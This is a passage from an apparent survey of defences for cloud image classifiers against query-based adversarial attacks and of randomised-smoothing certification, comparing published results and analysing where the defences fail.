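Experiments support noise more strongly than theory does, at least against attacks not designed to handle it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested the same method of adding Gaussian noise to each query, which they call Small Noise Defense. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 pixel levels, lowered clean accuracy from 91.34% to 90.57% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 76.13% to 75.47% on an ImageNet network.

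The evaluation included eight query attacks. The table shows the success rates of six of them on 250 ImageNet images, with 20,000 queries per image and an L2 limit of 5. Three of the six use only the classifier's labels, and the other three use its scores.

| Attack | Sees | No defence | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
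| GeoDA | Labels | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| SimBA | Scores | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |
| Bandit | Scores | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |

Noise weakens label-only attacks because they query points close to the decision boundary, where a tiny disturbance can change the label. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 changed the label of 2.1% of clean images but of about a quarter of the queries in these attacks. Boundary Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries fell from 84.6% to 20.0%.

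Byun and colleagues report that noise alone was not an effective defence against the eighth attack, Subspace. Subspace takes its search directions from the gradients of substitute networks on the attacker's own computer, so the cloud's noise doesn't affect those directions. Noise combined with adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%, or to 16.4% excluding images that the network misclassified before the attack.

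An attacker who stays with ordinary queries can also take larger steps. Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed against a CIFAR-10 network when ν and μ were both 0.01, and they criticise Byun and colleagues for overlooking larger steps and so overestimating how well small noise defends. The result fits Qin and colleagues' formula. Even if the noise multiplied the number of queries by 5.8, an attack that normally takes about 500 queries would take about 3,000, well within their budget of 10,000.

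Larger steps measure the margin's slope less accurately because the margin curves. On ImageNet, raising the step size μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender therefore benefits from noise larger than the steps an attacker can usefully take, but such noise also reduces accuracy on clean images. Qin and colleagues address this by first fine-tuning the network on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise.

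The next table gives some of their results for a large CIFAR-10 network, with 10,000 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.05 (12.75/255). They tuned the step size and the number of repeated queries to favour each attack. The attack columns show success rates.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Noise 0.02 | 93.60% | 95.0% | 52.2% | 88.4% |
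| Fine-tuning, noise 0.05 | 92.40% | 48.4% | 15.9% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 19.3% | 37.7% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial training, noise 0.05 | 87.40% | 15.8% | 10.9% | 27.0% |

Noise of 0.02 lowers clean accuracy by three points and barely hinders the NES and Square attacks. The strongest case for noise is in the last two rows, where it reduces Square's success rate by 23 points on a network that is already fairly robust.

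### Averaging repeated answers

An attacker can counter the noise by sending the same image K times and averaging the answers, which is the query version of EOT. This multiplies the number of queries by K but reduces the noise only by a factor of √K, as when a white-box attacker averages gradients. Qin and colleagues point out that a service that votes over many noisy copies of each query, as certified defences do, would do part of this averaging for the attacker.

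Byun and colleagues tried averaging with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 against noise of 0.01, using the most common of K labels as the answer. They conclude that a limited query budget makes the method unattractive. That is true at 10,000 queries, but their own results reverse as the budget grows:

| Total queries | Success without repeats | Success with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (K = 5) |
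| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (K = 5) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (K = 10) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (K = 20) |

The plain attack hardly improves after 50,000 queries, while the averaged attack is still improving at 200,000. Whether the defence works therefore depends on how many queries the service allows and what it charges for them.

Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging converges on the wrong value, because a curved function's average over the noise differs from its value at the centre. Their example is F(x) = xᵀx, the sum of the squared inputs, which is zero at x = 0 but averages dσ² under the noise, or about 15 for an ImageNet image with σ = 0.01. This example doesn't help the defender, since the average is xᵀx + dσ² at every x, and the constant cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. In any case, the attacker has to fool the noisy classifier, and the average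 describes that classifier better than the noiseless value does.

Qin and colleagues make a related argument with a second bound. As K grows, one of its noise terms shrinks to zero, but another approaches a value proportional to ν⁴d³/μ². They infer that averaging has a limited effect. But this is also an upper bound, so the remaining term is not an error the attacker must incur.

Their experiments had mixed results. The table shows attack success rates with noise of 0.02. The attacker can make up to 10,000 queries, whether or not it averages.

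| Attack | CIFAR-10, K = 1 | CIFAR-10, K = 10 | ImageNet, K = 1 | ImageNet, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 51.6% | 55.7% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 50.7% | 57.9% | 17.5% | 13.9% |
| Bandit | 30.4% | 45.7% | 39.6% | 51.0% |
| SignHunter | 63.3% | 80.9% | 46.8% | 56.9% |
| SimBA | 35.0% | 60.4% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| ECO | 28.0% | 20.7% | 33.4% | 30.8% |
| Square | 69.9% | 87.9% | 64.7% | 82.9% |

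NES gains little because it already averages over many random directions. Suppose an attacker can afford N comparisons and repeats each direction K times. In the linear approximation, the squared error of the gradient estimate is proportional to (K + 2ν²/μ²)/N, which is smallest when K is 1. A new direction averages out the noise as well as a repeat does, and it adds information about the gradient. The Square attack bets each step on a single comparison, so it benefits from making that comparison more reliable. (ECO, another search attack, is an exception, perhaps because it needs more steps than the budget then allows.)

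"Limited effect" is a fair description for NES but not for Square, whose failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 30.1% to 12.1% with no extra queries. The Square result matters more because an attacker can choose which attack to use.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) uses input noise as a baseline for its own defence. It tests the Square attack on a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, and reports that averaging reaches almost 80% success against input noise. The detailed results with ten answers per query are 82.7% for noise of 0.01 and 74.2% for noise of 0.02. With 25 answers, the rates rise to 97.0% and 94.9%. With 100, they fall to about 84%, probably because 10,000 queries then allow only 100 steps.

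The test of averaging ten answers did not give both attacks the same number of queries. It fixed the number of steps at 1,000, so the attack that averaged ten answers per step could use 10,000 queries, while the attack with single answers had only 1,000. In the main test, Square used up to 10,000 queries without averaging and fooled 89.8% of images at the lower noise level and 79.0% at the higher one. Averaging ten answers therefore brought no gain for the same number of queries, but averaging 25 did. Input noise failed as a defence in both cases.

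Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, and Fu and colleagues also ran the Square attack against input noise, without averaging. The set-ups differ too much for their results to be ranked.

| Tested by | Classifier | Noise | Query limit | Success, single answers | Success, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 69.9% | 87.9% (K = 10) |
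| Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 79.0% | 94.9% (K = 25) |
| Javeri and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 80.5% | Not tested |
| Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.02 | 2,500 | 46.7% | Not tested |

Fu and colleagues' figure includes the 4.2% of images that the classifier got wrong because of the noise alone. Their group, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, is separate from the designers of both input-noise defences. Dashtbani's and Javeri's papers both come from Sharif University of Technology and share a last author, so they count as the work of one other group. All of these later teams were promoting rival defences, but each adversarial example they found is still a case where the noise failed to protect the classifier.

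Some services could also detect repeated queries with the same image by comparing each query with earlier ones. Qin and colleagues doubt this is practical, because an attacker can leave long gaps between queries, and the service would then have to store and search a long history.

### Noise on the features and on the scores

In a split system, the cloud can add noise to the features instead of the image, as Nguyen and colleagues proposed in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024). According to Dashtbani and colleagues, Nguyen's group found that adding a small amount of noise just before the final layer improves robustness.

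If the cloud computes T(z) from features z, the linear approximation makes the noise

√2 · (ν/μ) · ‖∇T‖ / ‖∇f‖

times as large as the attacker's signal, where ∇T is the gradient with respect to the features and ∇f the gradient with respect to the image. The ratio of these gradients differs between networks, so the right amount of noise does too. Dashtbani and colleagues had to search for it separately on each network, and settled on standard deviations from 0.35 for VGG-16 to 3.0 for ResNet-50.

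In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, feature noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.64 points, and Square succeeded on 70.9% of images. Input noise of 0.02 lowered accuracy by 3.44 points, and Square succeeded on 79.0%. Feature noise had no such advantage on VGG-16, where it lowered accuracy by 2.99 points and input noise by only 0.51, and Square succeeded on about 55% of images with either. Averaging 25 answers per query also worked against feature noise, raising Square's success rate on ResNet-18 to 84.9%. Dashtbani and colleagues chose the noise levels themselves, so Nguyen and colleagues might have found better ones.

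Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies all the logits, the raw scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities, by one random number m. It doesn't change the image or the features. They usually draw m uniformly from 0.5 to 10 or from 0.5 to 1,000. Suppose a classifier with two labels has logits of 2 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 73% and 27%. With m = 0.5 the service reports 62% and 38%, and with m = 5 it reports 99.3% and 0.7%. The top label stays the same, so clean accuracy doesn't change, but the margin the attacker sees varies randomly from one query to the next. The scaling also makes the confidence scores less reliable for ordinary customers.

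With the wider range, the defence reduced Square's success rate on ResNet-18 from 100% to 43.1%. In the averaging test, ten answers per query left the success rate at 42.5%, but 25 to 100 answers raised it to between 62% and 76%, depending on the range of m.

However, averaging is an inefficient attack on this defence. The service multiplies every logit by the same m, so the ratio of two differences between logits doesn't depend on m. If the true logits are 6, 4 and 1, the top label leads the second by 2 and the third by 5, a ratio of 0.4. With m = 3, the service reports 18, 12 and 3, the leads are 6 and 15, and the ratio is still 0.4. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two labels tie, so an attacker can minimise it and get a noiseless measurement from every query.

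Dashtbani and colleagues assume the service returns the scaled logits, which are all this attack needs. If the service returns probabilities instead, their logarithms give the same ratio, as long as it reports enough digits. Dashtbani and colleagues tested only averaging, so their adaptive results probably overstate the robustness of Random Logit Scaling.

### Scores that mislead without noise

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence that Chen and colleagues published in 2022, distorts scores the same way every time, so an attacker can't average the distortion away. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals and, within each one, reports a rising margin when the true margin falls. An attacker who tries to lower the reported margin therefore moves the wrong way. An attacker can defeat the simplest version by raising the reported margin instead. A second version, AAA-sine,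 mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this.

Fu et al. and Dashtbani et al. describe nearly the same attack on AAA-sine. The attack reverses direction after several steps without progress. Dashtbani et al., who call it the Pendulum attack, raised Square's success rate on ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%. Fu et al. reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet network from 61.7% to 41.5%. The weakness is well supported, since two unrelated groups found it on different data.

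Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to withstand reversals. It also divides the margin into intervals of length τ, but cuts each interval into thin stripes that alternate between two rules. If the true margin lies a distance l above the bottom of its interval, the service reports one of two heights above the bottom:

- upper rule: hτ + (1 − h)l
- lower rule: hτ − hl

Their tests use τ = 6 and h = 0.3. Suppose an attacker has an image whose true margin of 3 falls in an upper stripe, so the service reports it as 3.9. A better image with a true margin of 2.4 falls in a lower stripe and appears as 1.08, so the attacker accepts it. A still better image with a true margin of 1.8 appears as either 3.06 or 1.26. Both are higher than 1.08, so the attacker rejects the image and is stuck.

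For a randomised version of this defence, Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary search attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, even with unlimited queries, where p is the chance of the upper rule and ε is the most that one step can change the margin. This bound limits the attacker, unlike the bounds for input noise. With τ = 6, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.5, it is 0.05%. But it requires a starting margin of at least τ, and it is useless if a single step can change the margin by more than half of τ. In the experiments, ordinary Square fooled about 30% of images, so the conditions for a small bound can't have held for many of them.

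The table shows part of their comparison on a WideResNet-50 network for ImageNet, with 2,500 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. Each entry is the accuracy under attack on images that the undefended network classified correctly.

| Version of Square | No defence | Noise 0.02 | AAA, simple version | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
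| Sometimes accepts a worse image | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverses when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

Fu and colleagues compare the lowest accuracy in each column, which puts Dashed Line Defense first at 60.9%. That figure comes from simulated annealing, an attack that often accepts worse images at first and does so less as it proceeds. The undefended network keeps 58.1% accuracy under the same attack, so Dashed Line Defense adds less than three points. Its high score may therefore be due more to the weakness of the attack than to the defence. The comparison also favours Dashed Line Defense over input noise, because none of the four attacks averages the classifier's answers to repeated queries.

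An attacker who knows τ and h doesn't need any of these tactics. The upper rule always gives a height of at least hτ and the lower rule at most hτ, so the attacker can tell from the reported value which rule the service used and solve for the true margin. A reported 1.08 is below hτ = 1.8, so it came from the lower rule, and the true margin is (1.8 − 1.08)/0.3 = 2.4. This works for every stripe pattern and for the randomised version, with one query per image. Fu and colleagues' case for the defence assumes that the attacker can't tell the two rules apart. This holds only if the service keeps τ and h secret, but an attacker could try a range of values for these two numbers or estimate them from the answers.

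Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense, published in October 2026, replaces such fixed rules with a calculation for each query. The cloud searches for scores whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the top label the same and changing the scores by no more than a set amount. For every answer, it must compute derivatives of the logits with respect to the image and solve a small optimisation problem. To reduce this computation on ImageNet, the defence adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores.

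When the Square attack made 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced its success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% for AAA-sine, 47.3% for Random Logit Scaling and 80.5% for input noise. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, the defence came second to AAA-sine, with an attack success rate of 33.8% compared with 26.7%. It also distorted the scores more than any defence it was compared with.

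Its explanation is less convincing than its results. The theory requires gradients more than 90° apart, but Javeri and colleagues measured an average angle of only 25° to 28° along Square's path on ten CIFAR-10 images. A small step 28° away from the best direction still lowers the margin 88% as fast as a step in the best direction. Their theorem for search attacks guarantees that an angle of 28° misleads the attacker in at least about 16% of very small steps. In the linear approximation, input noise equal to the attacker's step size misleads the attacker in 30% of steps. Something other than the angle must account for much of the protection, and an attacker who identified it might be able to get around it.

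Javeri and colleagues' adaptive tests used averaging with ten answers and the Pendulum attack, both on the vision transformer.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

They conclude from the higher figure in each row that Gradient Confusion is the most robust of the three. But ordinary Square fooled it on 33.8% of images, more than either adaptive attack did. Neither adaptive attack was adapted to Gradient Confusion. Averaging wastes queries on a defence that always gives the same answer, and Dashtbani and colleagues designed Pendulum for AAA. These experiments therefore leave Gradient Confusion's worst case largely untested. The test of Random Logit Scaling isn't independent, because of the shared author. The comparison also leaves out Dashed Line Defense.

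Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion all keep the predicted label unchanged, so they preserve clean accuracy but can't hinder an attacker who ignores the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that label-only attacks need many more queries. Byun and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker can manage the extra queries. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an L2 limit of 1, HopSkipJump fooled 86.4% of images within 2,000 queries. Under the same L2 limit, Random Logit Scaling cut Square's success rate on another CIFAR-10 network to 9.7%.

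## Robustness guarantees proved from noise

Tests with attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a proof based on noise can provide a lower bound. If a classifier averages its answers over many noisy copies of an input, a small change to the input can shift that average by only a limited amount. One can use this limit to compute a perturbation size within which no attack can change the answer. Certified accuracy at size r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a guarantee that covers perturbations up to size r.

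### From a privacy proof to a robustness proof

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, which treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If the output is a set of label scores, differential privacy limits how far an attacker can shift the distribution of those scores by changing the pixels.

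Write E[A(x)] for the average score that a label receives on input x over all draws of the noise. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this average equals the probability that the score exceeds t, added up over every threshold t from 0 to 1. A privacy budget of ε means that no permitted perturbation can change any of these probabilities by more than a factor of e^ε, so it can't change the average by more than that factor either. At worst, the attacker divides the top label's average by e^ε and multiplies the runner-up's by e^ε. The top label therefore stays ahead if

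E[A_top(x)] > e^(2ε) · E[A_next(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ

Here δ is a small allowance in the privacy definition, not a perturbation. It is zero for Laplace noise and positive for Gaussian noise.

Suppose that, under Laplace noise, the top label's score averages 0.90 and the next label's averages 0.05. With a budget of ε = 1, an attacker can lower the first average to no less than 0.33 and raise the second to no more than 0.14, so the top label cannot change. With ε = 1.91, the limits are 0.13 and 0.34, and the guarantee no longer holds. To keep it at that budget, the top label's average must be more than e^(2ε), or about 46, times the next. With only two labels, the top average would have to exceed 0.978.

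### Why a device's privacy budget gives little robustness

The budget of 1.91 came from Arden's privacy formula with light masking. Most of Arden's published budgets are larger. Its budget of 3.5 for CIFAR-10 would require a ratio of about 1,100, and its budget of 9.8 for accelerometer readings would require one of about 325 million. Even these ratios assume that the stated budget holds for the whole feature vector, which Arden's proof does not establish.

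The guarantee would also cover only the changes that the privacy definition covers. Arden's budget applies to two inputs that differ in one item, so for images it would limit an attacker who changes one pixel by any amount. Changing two pixels doubles the budget to 3.82 and raises the required ratio to about 2,100. Changing all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 raises the budget to nearly 2,000, which puts no meaningful limit on the attacker.

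PixelDP's condition also requires average scores. Arden's device could send 100 noisy copies so that the cloud could average their scores, but the total privacy budget would rise from 1.91 to 191. The server could also average the copies themselves, which would reduce the noise to a tenth of its original strength, so client-side noise provides little privacy when a server may see many noisy copies of the same input.

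### Noise scaled to the attack

PixelDP starts from the perturbation size L that the designer wants to withstand and scales the noise to it. For Laplace noise, the standard deviation is

σ = √2 · Δ · L / ε

Δ is the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, here measured per unit of change in the input. It equals 1 if the noise is added directly to the image. If the noise comes after a linear first layer, the designer can compute Δ from the layer's weights. If the noise comes later, the designer has to multiply the bounds for successive layers, and the product becomes looser with each layer. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early. They also hold the sensitivity fixed during training, because the network would otherwise learn to enlarge the values before the noise, which would void the guarantee.

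This design could suit split inference. The device would run one layer of known sensitivity and send its features once. The cloud would add fresh noise to those features many times and average the scores. The guarantee would cover changes to the original image, but the user would gain no privacy because the cloud would receive the features without noise.

PixelDP achieved 60% certified accuracy on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for L2 perturbations up to 0.1, but it lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. In a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 0.1 could alter one colour value by about 25 levels, or all 3,072 by less than half a level each.

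### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained a much larger guarantee from the same kind of noise. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input, classifies many such copies with an ordinary classifier f, and returns the most common label. If f gives that label with probability p, and p is above one half, the winner of the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

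R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For example, 84% of the curve lies below one standard deviation above the mean, so a label that wins 84% of the votes has a certified radius of σ.

The proof looks for the worst classifier consistent with p. A perturbation of length d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. To lose as many correct votes as possible, f should give the correct label to the copies that become rarest after the move, which are those lying furthest back, away from the direction of the perturbation. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. To give the correct label to a share p of the original cloud, it must have that boundary σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the image. After the move, the share of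 correct votes is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

The worst-case linear classifier's share of correct votes stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as many correct votes. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) can't be improved without more information about f, because f might be that linear classifier.

Noise doesn't make a linear classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that the smoothed version gives the same labels as the original, and that the certified radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. For a deep network, smoothing can change the boundary as well as measure the distance to it.

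The improvement over PixelDP is large. For example, when σ is 0.25 and a label wins 99.9% of the votes, PixelDP's formulas for Gaussian noise certify at most about 0.14, while the newer proof certifies 0.77. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, describes worst-case proofs of this kind as the best-performing approach to smoothing.

### The price of a vote

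The provider can't compute p exactly, so it estimates p by classifying noisy copies of the input. It first uses a small batch to choose the likely top class, then a larger, fresh batch to find a lower bound on p. If the classifier assigns the chosen class to all n copies in the larger batch, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), because any smaller p would produce that result less than once in a thousand attempts.

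The table gives the resulting radius for σ = 0.25 in this best possible case. The last column converts the radius into the largest change an attacker could make to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image at once.

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified L2 radius | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.375 | 1.7/255 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 2.8/255 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 | 3.7/255 |
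| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 | 4.4/255 |

Using a thousand times as many copies increases the radius only about two and a half times. The usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of about 1.74, which is well beyond every radius in the table. Certifying a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.25 would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label. With σ = 1, the correct label would need only about 96% of the votes, but few pictures remain recognisable under so much noise. The classifier may still resist many attacks of 8/255, but these certificates can't prove that it does.

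Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies of it. *RRISE* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, which is almost the same time per picture.

A cloud service need not do this much computation for every query. The provider can measure certified accuracy once on a test set, then answer customers with a vote over fewer noisy copies of each picture. With 100 copies, and so 100 runs of the classifier, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%. The classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the winning class's lead could have been due to chance. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

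An attacker can exploit abstention. A perturbation just inside the certified radius may reduce the correct label's share of the vote from 99% to 51%. The guarantee still holds, because the correct label would win a vote over unlimited copies, but 100 copies are too few to establish so narrow a lead. Even 27,000 copies would establish it only about half the time at the same confidence level. The provider of a content filter must therefore decide whether to block or admit pictures on which the filter abstains.

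### A denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier

A vote certifies very little if the classifier can't recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on such images, but a customer can't retrain a provider's model, and the provider may not want to maintain a second one. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead places a denoiser in front of the existing classifier. For each vote, the system adds noise to the image, removes as much as it can, and classifies the result.

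The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as a single classifier f. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, not the attacker's perturbation. A poor denoiser reduces the certified radius but does not invalidate it. Purification with a diffusion model uses similar components but has no such guarantee unless it also includes a vote and a bound on p.

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers to restore the original picture and to preserve the classifier's label. The second objective left strange artefacts in the images but produced better certificates. To protect a classifier whose gradients they could not compute, they trained the denoiser with substitute networks. The table shows certified accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

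| Defence | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting without a denoiser | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| Denoiser trained with substitute networks | 48% | 31% | 12% |
| Denoiser trained with the actual network | 50% | 33% | 14% |
| Network retrained on noisy images | 62% | 52% | 39% |

They also tried the method on the image services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The denoisers increased certified accuracy on all four services without access to their models. To limit the cost, the team sent only 100 noisy copies of each picture, which at σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius above 0.375. A customer would pay for 100 queries per answer, or 100,000 to raise that limit to 0.95.

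The customer adds the noise and counts the votes, so the guarantee protects the customer from adversarial images but does not protect the provider from a dishonest customer.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. At each timestep t of its denoising process, the model expects the image multiplied by √αₜ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 − αₜ. To match the smoothing noise, they choose the timestep at which

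σ² = (1 − αₜ) / αₜ

They then multiply the noisy image by √αₜ and run the model once. A single step worked better here than the usual long sequence, which adds fresh noise at each step and tends to add false details, so the result may be a sharp picture of the wrong object. A more advanced sampler without fresh noise beat the single step. With σ = 0.5, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

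The next table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each entry uses the best of several noise levels for that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row.

| Method | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 | L2 2.0 | L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The classifier behind the 71.1% figure had 82.8% accuracy on unattacked images. Larger models and extra training data account for part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 63.0% with a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset and 55.7% with a different classifier trained only on CIFAR-10.

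Even the 71.1% result is a narrow guarantee. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, and if they all change by the same amount, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of a pixel level in each.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. On an A100 graphics processor, the CIFAR-10 system classified 825 noisy copies per second, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate take about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Read literally, this means the 10,000 copies for one certificate take more than four hours, but if 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, they take about eight minutes.

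### Certified results and costs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to avoid using one noise level, σ, for every image, because a small σ limits the certified radius and a large σ makes the classifier less accurate. But σ can't simply depend on the image, because an attacker who changes the image might also change σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. They use one vote to choose and certify σ and another to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two votes' certified radii.

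Their ImageNet results use 10,000 copies. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the picture.

| Method | Clean | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 | L2 1.5 | L2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

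Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at the three middle radii, but ordinary smoothing beats dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5 with σ = 0.5, and at 2.0 with σ = 1. The advantage of dual smoothing is that one system offers some protection at all these radii. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing took 22.58 seconds per picture, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing. In the same experiments, ordinary smoothing with σ = 1 certified only 7.32% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 1.75, which is roughly the radius needed to cover a change of 8/255 to every value.

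Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, return to differential privacy. They treat each step of a guided diffusion model as a private computation and add up the privacy losses to get a guarantee for the whole sequence. They report that this can improve both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the difference between denoised images and the clean ones a classifier was trained on. According to the paper, denoising in many steps is slow and lets errors accumulate.

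Other work from 2026 aims to reduce the number of votes:

- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network near each image. It reports higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing and nearly ten times the speed. Counting votes is slower but requires no such approximation.
- *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates its predictions on images for which the vote is known.
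- *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also uses a cheaper substitute for the full certificate. Its guarantee is marginal, which means that it limits the error rate across a population of inputs and not for each input separately.

A marginal guarantee is weaker against an attacker who can choose the picture. If one certificate in a thousand is wrong on average, the attacker can look for the pictures whose certificates are wrong.

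*LipNeXt* (2026) argues against voting because a certificate can be wrong by chance and each one takes thousands of passes through the network. It instead builds networks whose output provably changes no faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, so the guarantee is deterministic. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* nevertheless judges that smoothing scales better to large models and data sets and gives higher certified accuracy.

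### What the proof does not cover

The guarantee covers only the label that wins the vote, so a single noisy pass can still be wrong. Suppose a classifier with σ = 0.25 gives the correct label to 99% of noisy copies. Its certified radius is 0.58, so an attack of size 0.5 can't change which label wins. But the attack could reduce the correct share to 63%, and a service that classifies only one copy would be wrong more than a third of the time. An attacker who could submit the same picture to that service five times would have a 90% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

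The guarantee also covers only the type of perturbation the designer chose the noise for. Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 distance, and other distances need different noise or a different proof. The choice of noise affects how many images can be certified. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that earlier methods certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images with uniform noise and at most 60.4% with Laplace noise, at a distance of 0.5 measured as the sum of all the changes. Everyday changes to an image can far exceed these limits. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture changes up to 96 colour values from one extreme to the other, an L2 distance of nearly 10.

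Adding noise to a hidden layer certifies robustness to changes in that layer's values. If the cloud adds noise with σ = 0.25 to the features and 100,000 votes agree, the radius of 0.95 applies to the features. Dividing that radius by the sensitivity of the device's layers gives the radius for the image. If those layers can magnify a change tenfold, the radius for the image is 0.095. Without a bound on their sensitivity, the image has no certified radius. Shredder and Learn2Perturb both add noise to features without such a bound, so voting over their noisy answers would not by itself certify the image. The radius of 0.95 does apply directly to an interceptor who alters the features in transit, provided the cloud adds its noise after the features arrive.

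## Attacks on split models and commercial cloud services

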